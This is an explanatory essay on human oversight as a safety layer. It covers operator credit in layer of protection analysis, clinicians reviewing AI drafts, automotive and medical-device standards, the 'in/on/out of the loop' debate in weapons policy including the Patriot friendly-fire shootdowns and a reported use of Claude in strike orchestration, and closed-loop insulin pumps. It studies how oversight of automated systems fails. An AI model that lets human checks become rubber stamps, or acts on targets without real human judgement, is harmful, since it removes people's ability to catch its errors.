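The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, considers an operator part of the safety system if a safety function needs the operator to act. Engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails 1 time in 10, a figure HSE presents as an assumption, not a measurement. HSE accepts that a plant may achieve 1 in 100, but no better, if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring all three. HSE wrote this while parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts.

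The operator is also only one part of the response. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (last updated in 2020), counts the sensor, the alarm display, the operator and the equipment the operator uses to act as parts of it. The 61508 Association (2024) likewise places all four inside the safety system.

Under the definition in *Safety Related Alarm*, from EEMUA (an association of industrial equipment users), an alarm provides a risk reduction of more than ten only if the whole function, including the operator's response, fails less than 1 time in 10. Suppose the sensor and alarm fail 1 time in 100, the valve 2 times in 100 and the operator 10 times in 100. The whole function then fails about 13 times in 100, so it misses the target even though each part seems fairly reliable on its own. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety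 functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls such a function "sub-SIL".

Hospitals have the same problem when a detector works well but the response to its warnings is weak. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, discuss AI that recognises deteriorating patients. Existing systems without AI identify many of these patients, but staff do not always escalate treatment after a warning. If the response fails, a more accurate detector may not make patients safer.

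### An alarm response, step by step

Chemical companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a hazardous event by itself and does not depend on what caused the event or on the other safeguards. For a vessel that holds gas under pressure, the analysis could go as follows.

1. The analyst chooses one cause and one consequence. Here, a pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, so the control system keeps feeding in gas until the vessel bursts.
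2. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs. This sensor fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
3. The analyst lists the safeguards that qualify as protection layers. A second sensor sets off a high-pressure alarm, and the operator closes the gas supply by hand. This response fails 1 time in 10. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens without anyone's help. It fails 1 time in 100.
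4. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the cause by each layer's probability of failure on demand:

   0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year, or one in 10,000 years

5. The analyst compares the result with the company's limit for an accident of this severity. If the limit is one in 10,000 years, the design just passes.

Now suppose that the designers saved money by connecting the alarm to the sensor that controls the gas supply. When that sensor sticks at a low reading, the alarm never sounds. The operator is as alert and well trained as before, but has nothing to respond to, and earns no credit:

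0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts a year, or one in 1,000 years

The vessel is now ten times as likely to burst, and the design fails. Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent.

Safeguards can also share parts other than sensors. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the engineering company Petro Solutions, also rules out shared valves, communication networks and input cards if they played a part in the original failure. The International Society of Automation (ISA) describes designers who claim a tenfold risk reduction for their control system and another tenfold reduction for an alarm that has its own sensors but runs through the same system. A crash of the shared computer could disable both, so the designers are in effect claiming that the computer fails only 1 time in 100.

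Two safety measures can also depend on the same person. If an operator fails to respond to an alarm 1 time in 10, the plant might add a second alarm for the same operator. With high dependence between the two responses, THERP's formula gives a 5.5 in 100 chance that both fail, so the second alarm cuts failures by a little under half. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 treats the responses as independent, which gives 1 in 100 and overstates the reduction as nine tenths.

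### What an alarm response must satisfy

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists four properties of a valid layer: it is specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Here, "specific" means that the response must prevent this particular gas vessel from bursting, and "auditable" means that the company must be able to test the response and inspect the records.

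HSE repeats more detailed conditions for safety alarms from EEMUA's guide to alarm systems. Each alarm needs a clear written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and operators need training in it. The alarm must look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay visible while it is active. The company must also state and verify its claims about the operator's workload and performance.

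An operator's response to an alarm gets no credit if there is too little time to complete it. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, another AIChE paper, describes a tool that compares the time available with the time an operator needs to decide and act. Suppose a vessel would burst 20 minutes after the alarm. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to work out what is wrong and 8 to reach and close the valve, which leaves 5 minutes to spare. If the alarm sounds only 12 minutes before the burst, the response gets no credit, because it takes 15 minutes even when the operator makes no mistakes. The tool tests whether a response qualifies for a credit of 1 failure in 10 and does not cover claims of 1 in 100.

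Too many alarms can also overwhelm a good operator. The standard British example is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, which HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends reading about as background. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, more than anyone could have dealt with, even though each might have been manageable alone.

These conditions make it possible to compare an operator with the endocrinologist who approves an AI draft on a thyroid nodule.

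| Condition | Operator and high-pressure alarm | Clinician and AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A burst vessel | Needless biopsies and missed cancers |
| Trigger | The alarm | None, because a wrong draft may look like a correct one |
| Response | Close one valve | Reconsider the case |
| Time | Calculated in advance | Whatever the clinic allows |
| Independence | A separate sensor | Often the same images, seen alongside the software's answer |
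| Test | Drills and alarm records | Known errors planted among the drafts, or an audit |

The biggest difference is that an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while the clinician has no such signal and must find the wrong AI drafts among the correct ones. An assumed failure rate for alarm responses is therefore poor evidence about clinicians. Researchers have since measured directly how often clinicians catch AI errors.

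A human check can be more or less independent of the system it checks. A clinician who judges the nodule from the draft alone is in the same position as the operator whose alarm uses the failed sensor. Looking at the images helps, but if the probe was badly placed, the clinician and the software are relying on the same poor images. A clinician who has examined the patient has another source of information.

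The number of errors matters as well. Suppose a clinic produces 100 AI drafts a day, five of them wrong, and its clinicians miss 1 error in 10. About 180 wrong reports would get through each year. HSE defines a low-demand safeguard as one that the plant needs no more than once a year, so the same failure rate there would mean at most one missed alarm a decade on average.

### Drivers and controllability

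Car makers take account of human intervention at an earlier stage, when they decide how rigorously to engineer a part. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, appeared in 2011 and reached its second edition in 2018. Under it, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver or others nearby could avoid it. The last rating is controllability. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, it affects the result like this:

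| Controllability | Share of average drivers or other people involved who could avoid harm | Required rigour, from A (lowest) to D |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99 per cent or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90 to 99 per cent | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90 per cent | D |

A manufacturer that overestimates drivers' ability to cope with a fault may build the part to requirements that are too lax. It can support its rating of that ability by testing people. The standard's guidance mentions a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope with the fault, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that at least 85 per cent of drivers can do so. If the true figure were only 85 per cent, all 20 would succeed less than 4 per cent of the time (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039). To show 99 per cent with the same confidence, a manufacturer would need about 300 successes in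 a row. A hospital would need about as many to show that its clinicians catch 99 per cent of a certain AI error.

The assessment assumes a driver who is fit to drive, for example not tired. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, explains why this assumption may be optimistic when the car does most of the driving. Such a car might go 100,000 kilometres before having an accident, and by then the driver may trust it too much to take over in time. The chapter says the car needs a "human in the loop", although a driver who only supervises is "on the loop" by the definitions used here.

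### The order of risk controls for medical devices

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, which covers risk management from a device's conception to its disposal. The standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so manufacturers have to set their own criteria. ISO (2019) published the third edition, confirmed it in 2025 and lists it as current. Work on revising the accompanying guidance began in July 2026, according to *Medical devices*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

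It does specify an order in which manufacturers must consider ways to reduce a risk:

1. **Safe design and manufacture**, which removes the hazard or makes it less likely. A developer could limit thyroid software to measuring nodules, so that it never recommends a biopsy.
2. **Protective measures in the device or its manufacture.** The software could refuse to grade an image of poor quality.
3. **Information for safety and, where appropriate, training.** The manual could warn that the software is unreliable for a rare type of nodule.

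A clinician's check usually belongs in the last group. If the manufacturer states in the manual that a clinician must review every result, it is relying on an instruction. Software that withholds a report until a clinician signs it adds a protective measure, but it ensures only that somebody signs. Whether the person reads the report and can recognise an error still depends on information, training and working conditions.

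The standard ranks human checks last but still allows them. A manufacturer may use several controls together, and some risks leave no better option. The manufacturer must verify that each control works and consider whether it creates new risks. A manufacturer that relies on a clinician to review the output therefore needs evidence that the review works, and must consider automation bias as one of the risks. Under the 2012 European edition, manufacturers could not count information for users as reducing risk. The EU has since replaced the directive on which that restriction was based.

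Habli and colleagues argue that developers often make the mistake of building an AI tool in isolation and then adding a clinician as a late "bolt-on", partly to satisfy National Health Service (NHS) guidance that a human must take the final decision. The clinician can then either recheck everything, losing much of the time the AI was supposed to save, or trust the AI and give up some control.

Habli and colleagues suggest considering another arrangement, called decision referral. The AI decides the cases in which it is highly certain and leaves the rest to clinicians, who do not recheck its decisions. Humans are out of the loop for the cases the AI decides, so the developer has to show that the AI is safe there by itself. They add that the share of clinicians' time saved may be smaller than the share of cases the AI decides, since it takes the easiest ones.

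### Degrees of autonomy in medical equipment

The general rules for medical equipment did not fully cover machines that act with little human help. In 2017 the IEC tried to fill that gap with a technical report, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC TR 60601-4-1), which is still in its first edition. It offers guidance but no requirements, because its drafters thought the technology was changing too fast to standardise.

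The drafters began with a definition from robotics, which calls a machine autonomous if it can do its job from what it senses, without human intervention, but they recognised that this might need refining. The report treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and advises manufacturers to avoid the word "automatic" when describing that degree and to use "autonomous" with care. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that a manufacturer rates four functions separately: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. These resemble the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed for automation in general.

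An automated external defibrillator, one of the report's worked examples, shows why the functions need separate treatment. The device monitors the heart's rhythm and determines whether a shock is appropriate. With the common semi-automatic kind, a bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock. The bystander usually cannot judge the rhythm, so this step does not protect against an incorrect diagnosis, but it does let the bystander wait until no one is touching the patient.

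The drafters expected autonomy to bring benefits such as faster reactions, more consistent procedures and, in some cases, lower risk. They also warned that automation, which airlines had often added to reduce risk, had become a major contributor to some fatal accidents. Once operators become supervisors, manufacturers need to consider whether operators know what the machine is doing, how fast they can react and whether they can detect its errors.

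A human may be unable to intervene usefully. The RAPS chapter gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, where the surgeon may sense too little and decide too slowly to help. It may then be safer to take the human out of the loop during the procedure and review the robot's performance periodically. Such a review comes too late to protect the patient being operated on, so the robot itself has to be reliable enough.

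### Leveson's view of the human as a controller

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to treating accidents mainly as chains of failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents also happen when every component works as specified, because the parts interact in ways nobody controlled. Her model, STAMP, describes safety as a control problem in which people and computers are controllers that act on a process and receive feedback about it.

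Each controller relies on a process model, its picture of the process's current state and how the process will respond. A human's process model is a mental one. If it is wrong, a careful and competent person can do something dangerous that makes sense given what they believe. At Milford Haven, the control system showed operators that a valve was open when it was closed, while liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave.

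Leveson's method of hazard analysis looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. For a nurse who controls a pump that delivers a drug to raise blood pressure, they could be:

- failing to increase the dose when the patient's pressure falls
- increasing it when the pressure is already too high
- increasing it too late
- stopping the drug too soon

The analyst then asks what could lead the nurse to do each one. For example, the monitor may show an old reading, or a colleague may have changed the dose without telling anyone. If software also adjusts the pump, the nurse needs a correct mental model of both the software and the patient. Telling the nurse to be more careful would not fix any of these causes.

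Leveson's analysis explains why an operator fails and what would help, which a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 leaves out. It does not yield a failure rate, which she considers a strength because she doubts that anyone can calculate meaningful probabilities for human error or software. But a hospital choosing between two safeguards still needs to estimate how often each one works, which it could do by testing them.

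Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, similarly criticise how developers assess AI, writing that safety work often focuses on technical criteria such as overall performance, although the system operates among people and organisations.

### Recovery that nobody planned

Safety calculations credit only responses that engineers have foreseen, but people can also respond in ways that engineers did not foresee. The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a safety consultancy, values operators partly because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid the unnecessary shutdown that an automatic trip would cause.

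People can also recover from failures that no procedure covers. In 1989, an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 232 destroyed all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The designers had considered this so unlikely that the crew had no instructions for it. The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

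A layer of protection analysis would have given the crew no credit, because nobody had specified or tested the response. That would have been reasonable, since another crew might well have failed. US investigators later concluded that airlines could not train crews to land in those conditions. But if the designers had removed the pilots' direct control over the engines because it earned no credit, everyone would probably have died. Engineers can leave unplanned recovery out of their calculations and still keep the controls that make it possible.

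Intensive care depends on this kind of adjustment every day. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (2020), Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, including Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, studied how staff give intravenous drugs. FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, maps the activities that make up a piece of work and traces how variation in one affects the others. It describes how people actually do the work, which may differ from the written procedure.

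Furniss and colleagues reported that staff sometimes gave a drug before anyone had prescribed it, or used a drip site that showed early signs of infection. Staff also decided which drugs to give first and varied in how thoroughly they double-checked each other. The researchers did not classify these variations as good or bad. They concluded that staff have to adapt when they face conflicting demands that nobody can easily reconcile, for example when a patient needs a drug at once but the rules require a prescription first.

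The double check would make a weak protection layer because its thoroughness varies and two nurses reading the same label under the same time pressure can easily make the same mistake. A pump that could not start without a prescription would be more consistent, and it would rank above an instruction to check in ISO 14971's order of priority. It would also stop a nurse who has good reason to start early. The study does not show how often starting early helps or harms patients, so its findings are not enough to judge whether the added consistency would justify that restriction.

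A technical safeguard does not always reduce human error. Some infusion pumps contain software that warns about doses outside set limits. In English hospitals, researchers found errors in 10.3 per cent of infusions with these "smart" pumps and 10.8 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the errors had little potential to harm patients. A hospital that wants to replace a nurse's check with software, or add a nurse's check to software, has to measure how well each works in its own wards.

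## In, on and out of the loop in weapons policy, 1960s to 2026

In weapons policy, "human in the loop" came to mean a promise that a person would decide whether to use force. Governments have rarely stated how often that person would stop a mistaken attack, whereas safety engineers give an operator credit only for a response they can specify and test.

The phrase "human in the loop" entered military technology as a technical description. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, who reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without (recounted in DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026). Guided weapons of the period included both kinds.

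### Steering a bomb by television

In Vietnam in 1967, the US Navy began using the Walleye, a glide bomb with a television camera in its nose. The pilot picked a target on a cockpit screen, locked the bomb's tracker onto it and released the bomb, which then steered itself. A later version added a radio link so someone in an aircraft could watch the picture from the falling bomb and move its aiming point.

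That person was literally in a control loop. They saw how far off course the bomb was, corrected its path and saw the result. Engineers still call this "man-in-the-loop" guidance.

To correct a weapon's course late in its flight, an operator needs enough time as well as a working link. On 12 April 1999 the crew of a US F-15E steered a weapon of this kind towards a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge just before the weapon did, and at least ten people were killed. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, said the crew member guiding the weapon had less than a second to react. A critic later calculated that the video NATO had shown ran faster than real time. In 2000 a committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that the crew member probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, even on the critic's figures.

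### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows an object, and its computer classifies the object by features such as speed, height and path. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond. They sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself, got no reply and fired.

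The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings appeared in 2004, identified several causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because its designers had based them on missiles from around the world and not on the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic that other units shared.
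- Instructors had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq. This time the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, batteries had to keep their launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order.

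By the definitions used here, the crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop and the crew that shot down the Hornet was on the loop. Both crews relied on the computer's classification and had little to check it against.

In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported on the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries had faced nine ballistic missiles and engaged all of them. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile, even a tiny rate of misclassification was likely to cause some accidents. The system's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but none occurred. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it recognised would require changes to the software, displays and training.

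John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, regardless of the crew's formal authority.

### Human Rights Watch's three categories

Officials were by then using the phrase to state policy. Brian Burridge, who commanded British forces in the Iraq war, wrote in 2003 that the military could not take the human "out of the loop". His reason, which DiNapoli quotes, was that under the law of armed conflict a person is expected to make the last assessment of whether an attack is proportionate. In 2009 the US Air Force predicted in a plan for unmanned aircraft that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. The earliest monitoring use in Anderson and Fort's survey came two years later.

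Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic popularised a threefold classification in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons by what they need from a person:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon can select targets and use force only when a human commands it.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can do both by itself, under an operator who can override it.
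- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

This changed the meaning of "the loop". The person guiding a Walleye bomb by radio kept receiving feedback and correcting its course. Human Rights Watch's definition requires only that a human give the command, so someone who orders an attack and never sees the result would still be in the loop.

Human Rights Watch argued that weapons with very limited supervision belonged with those that had none, even if a human could override them. The US Army's C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is a difficult case. The system detects and tracks a round, an operator certifies the target, and the gun fires hundreds of shells. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli said the human's part was to press a button authorising everything else, close to the limit of human reaction speed.

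### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its own policy on autonomous weapons in the same month as *Losing Humanity*. The current version is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons be designed so that their commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the Department of Defense announcement.

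Requiring "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force differs from requiring a human in the loop. A commander may exercise that judgement before launch, when deciding to send a weapon into an area. The judgement concerns the use of force, which is broader than the choice of each target, and the word "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, interprets the policy as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of the weapon itself.

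The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute). The directive permits such weapons, even though no human is in the loop when they choose a target. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the revision was not a major policy change.

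The directive does require weapons to perform reliably in realistic tests, and the people who use them to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons are exempt from that review if an operator supervises them, for instance when they protect a base from a sudden missile attack.

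A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This category can include missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile's sensor will detect only the intended target when it switches on. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the crew uses it.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The White House repeated the commitment in a 2024 framework for AI in national security. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with "associated guidance". It did not mention the Nuclear Posture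 Review.

The same memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. No update appears to have been published by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

Officials often describe the policy in terms the directive does not use. In 2021 an officer responsible for defences against drones said that the military had no authority to take a human out of the loop. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an account of the 2026 revision, quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is true only if the loop includes the decision to activate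 the weapon, and by that definition almost any weapon would have a human in the loop.

Congress may put the directive's phrase into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what that judgement would look like.

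CSIS wants the directive's definition to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have shared the work, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a target. But a rule that a human must approve each strike would be much weaker if approvals took only seconds.

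### Which loop?

A training card for UK defence projects, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, says that many people who use the phrase never specify the loop. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the launch but not for the final approach.

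People can reach opposite conclusions about whether a human is in the loop, depending on how broadly they define it. DiNapoli cites James Baker, a former US judge, who argues that a human is always in the loop because someone wrote the code and chose to deploy the system. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

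Writers also disagree about the terms even when they discuss the same task. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO-accredited centre on air power, uses definitions that differ from those of both Human Rights Watch and the UK card.

| Source | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | The weapon needs a human command to use force | A human can override the weapon |
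| UK training card | The system needs human input at every stage | A human monitors and can intervene |
| Cowen and Williams | The user has complete control to start or stop the automation | The user controls only the planning |

Human Rights Watch defines an operator who can stop an attack already under way as "on the loop", but Cowen and Williams treat the power to stop the automation as part of being "in the loop". The UK card also describes people as "over", "beside" and "after" the loop, and warns that human involvement can change during an operation.

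### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. In a 2014 paper it gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information. The weapon cannot fire without that person, but Article 36 argued that they do not meaningfully control it.

According to the philosopher Peter Asaro, legitimate control requires a trained, well-informed person who is responsible for the decision and has enough time to deliberate. Most people pressing the fire button, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, would fail at least one of these conditions. Data protection law uses a similar phrase, "meaningful human involvement", for decisions about individuals.

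Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader account with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, such as the need to spare civilians. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. A weapon could therefore meet both without a human in the loop, and the fire button would fail them despite having a human in the loop.

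The US has preferred the term "judgment" to "control". Control suggests that someone can keep steering a weapon or call it back, which nobody can do with an artillery shell. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, similarly argues that loop language implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack, and that policy should emphasise the judgement of whoever authorises force beforehand.

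But a judgement made beforehand can become out of date. At Grdelica, the decision to bomb the bridge came before anyone on the mission could see the train. The video link at least gave the crew a few seconds to notice it. The longer a weapon searches on its own, the more the original judgement depends on the important facts staying the same.

Governments have combined the terms in different ways. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, describes British policy as "meaningful human control" achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

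### The case for dropping the loop

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using loop terms to assess AI and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. One of his objections is that, as with the AMRAAM, whether a human is in the loop depends on where someone draws the loop. The problem gets worse when one system does many jobs. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft that take instructions from a human pilot. If one of them leaves its task to deal with a threat to the pilot, it is unclear whether the earlier instruction still counts as human involvement.

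He also objects that the terms set no minimum standard for the human's role, so a person who can understand and change a decision counts the same as one who approves everything.

Loop language can also hide what designers decided earlier. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Steering control had moved to another station without the crew intending it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

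DiNapoli's most general complaint is that people who use the loop metaphor start with the machine and then look for a place to put the human. He would assess people and machines as one system and ask how much control people keep at each stage, including design and testing.

He concedes that loop terms may be useful for a single, isolated and well-defined decision. Many weapons decisions can be put in that form, so the terms still have substantial use. For one engagement, they specify who must act first. If the radio link fails or the operator looks away, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop may still fire. An inspector can test for this difference, but it is much harder to test whether control is meaningful.

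The two Patriot accidents support different sides of this argument. The Tornado's crew died even though an operator had to give the order to fire, which supports DiNapoli's objection that a human's presence guarantees little. But a battery that needed an order to fire would not have shot at the Hornet merely because an officer made the launchers ready. The loop terms distinguish batteries that need an order from those that don't, and a standard of meaningful control without that distinction would not address the setting that led to the Hornet pilot's death.

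### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. A working text that delegates debated in 2025 combined the competing terms in a call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but Russia, the US and Israel opposed them.

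On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years developing rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the task is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block the final text.

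## Medical devices and decision support before generative AI, 1970s to 2018

Medicine had control loops in the original engineering sense long before it adopted the phrase "human in the loop". In the 1970s the US company Miles Laboratories developed the Biostator, a bedside machine for people with diabetes. It continuously drew blood, measured its glucose, and infused insulin if the level was too high or sugar solution if it was too low. Staff had to attend the machine, but they did not set the dose from minute to minute.

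### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over time, and too much can make a person unconscious within hours. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the MiniMed 670G, a wearable system from the company Medtronic that automates much of the dosing. It works in a cycle:

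1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. It measures the fluid between cells, where changes appear several minutes later than in the blood.
2. An algorithm compares the reading with a target, normally 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and calculates how much insulin to give.
3. A pump delivers the insulin under the skin.
4. The person's glucose changes, and the next reading starts the cycle again.

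The calculation resembles the rule that Tustin fitted to wartime gunners, with a term added for past errors:

insulin rate ≈ a × (glucose − target) + b × (accumulated past differences) + c × (rate of change of glucose)

The algorithm then makes an allowance for insulin that is still working in the body.

Engineers call the system a hybrid because the user still has to tell the device about meals. Before eating, the user enters an estimate of the meal's carbohydrate, the device calculates a dose, and the user confirms the dose. Someone who needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate would take six units for a meal containing 60 grams.

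The user knows about the meal before glucose starts to rise, so the announcement gives the system information that its sensor cannot yet detect. Feedback alone corrects an error only after it appears. Early notice matters because injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, and by then much of the meal may already be in the blood.

If the user doesn't announce the meal, the algorithm responds only when the readings rise. Suppose the pump normally gives one unit an hour and has a limit of three. It can add only two units an hour, so glucose stays high during the three hours it needs to deliver the six units that the user would have taken at the start. A more aggressive algorithm would bring glucose down sooner, but much of the late insulin would still be working after the meal had been absorbed, and glucose could then fall too low. The same problem of delay limits a pilot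 in the crossover model.

*Fully Automated Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Versus Semiautomated Hybrid Control* (2008), by Stuart Weinzimer and colleagues, compared the two methods in 17 adolescents over 34 hours in hospital. Eight had fully automatic control, and nine also received a small manual dose of insulin 15 minutes before each meal. After meals, glucose peaked at an average of 226 mg/dL in the first group and 194 mg/dL in the second. The groups were small, but the result shows that human input can improve a system that is able to run without it.

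The 670G can reduce or stop insulin, but it cannot remove insulin already in the body, and unlike the Biostator, it cannot give sugar. So if glucose falls too low, the user or someone else also has to notice and provide something sweet to eat or drink.

With the same device, the user is therefore in the loop for mealtime doses, which wait for confirmation, and on the loop for the adjustments every five minutes, which may happen while the user is asleep.

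### How the standard and the regulator treat the operator

The international standard for physiological closed-loop controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, applies when a controller adjusts something measured from the patient, such as glucose or body temperature. IEC's 2007 loop diagram includes the patient as a component, the "patient transfer element", which converts a dose into a change in the body. MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-1-10 Scope (Physiological closed loop controllers)* quotes the standard's explanation that it was needed partly because this component is so hard to characterise.

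The diagram has no box for the operator, although the standard notes that an operator can be aware of disturbances, which the controller usually cannot predict. A meal is one such disturbance. The diagram therefore includes people who wear an insulin pump as patients, but not as operators who know they are about to eat.

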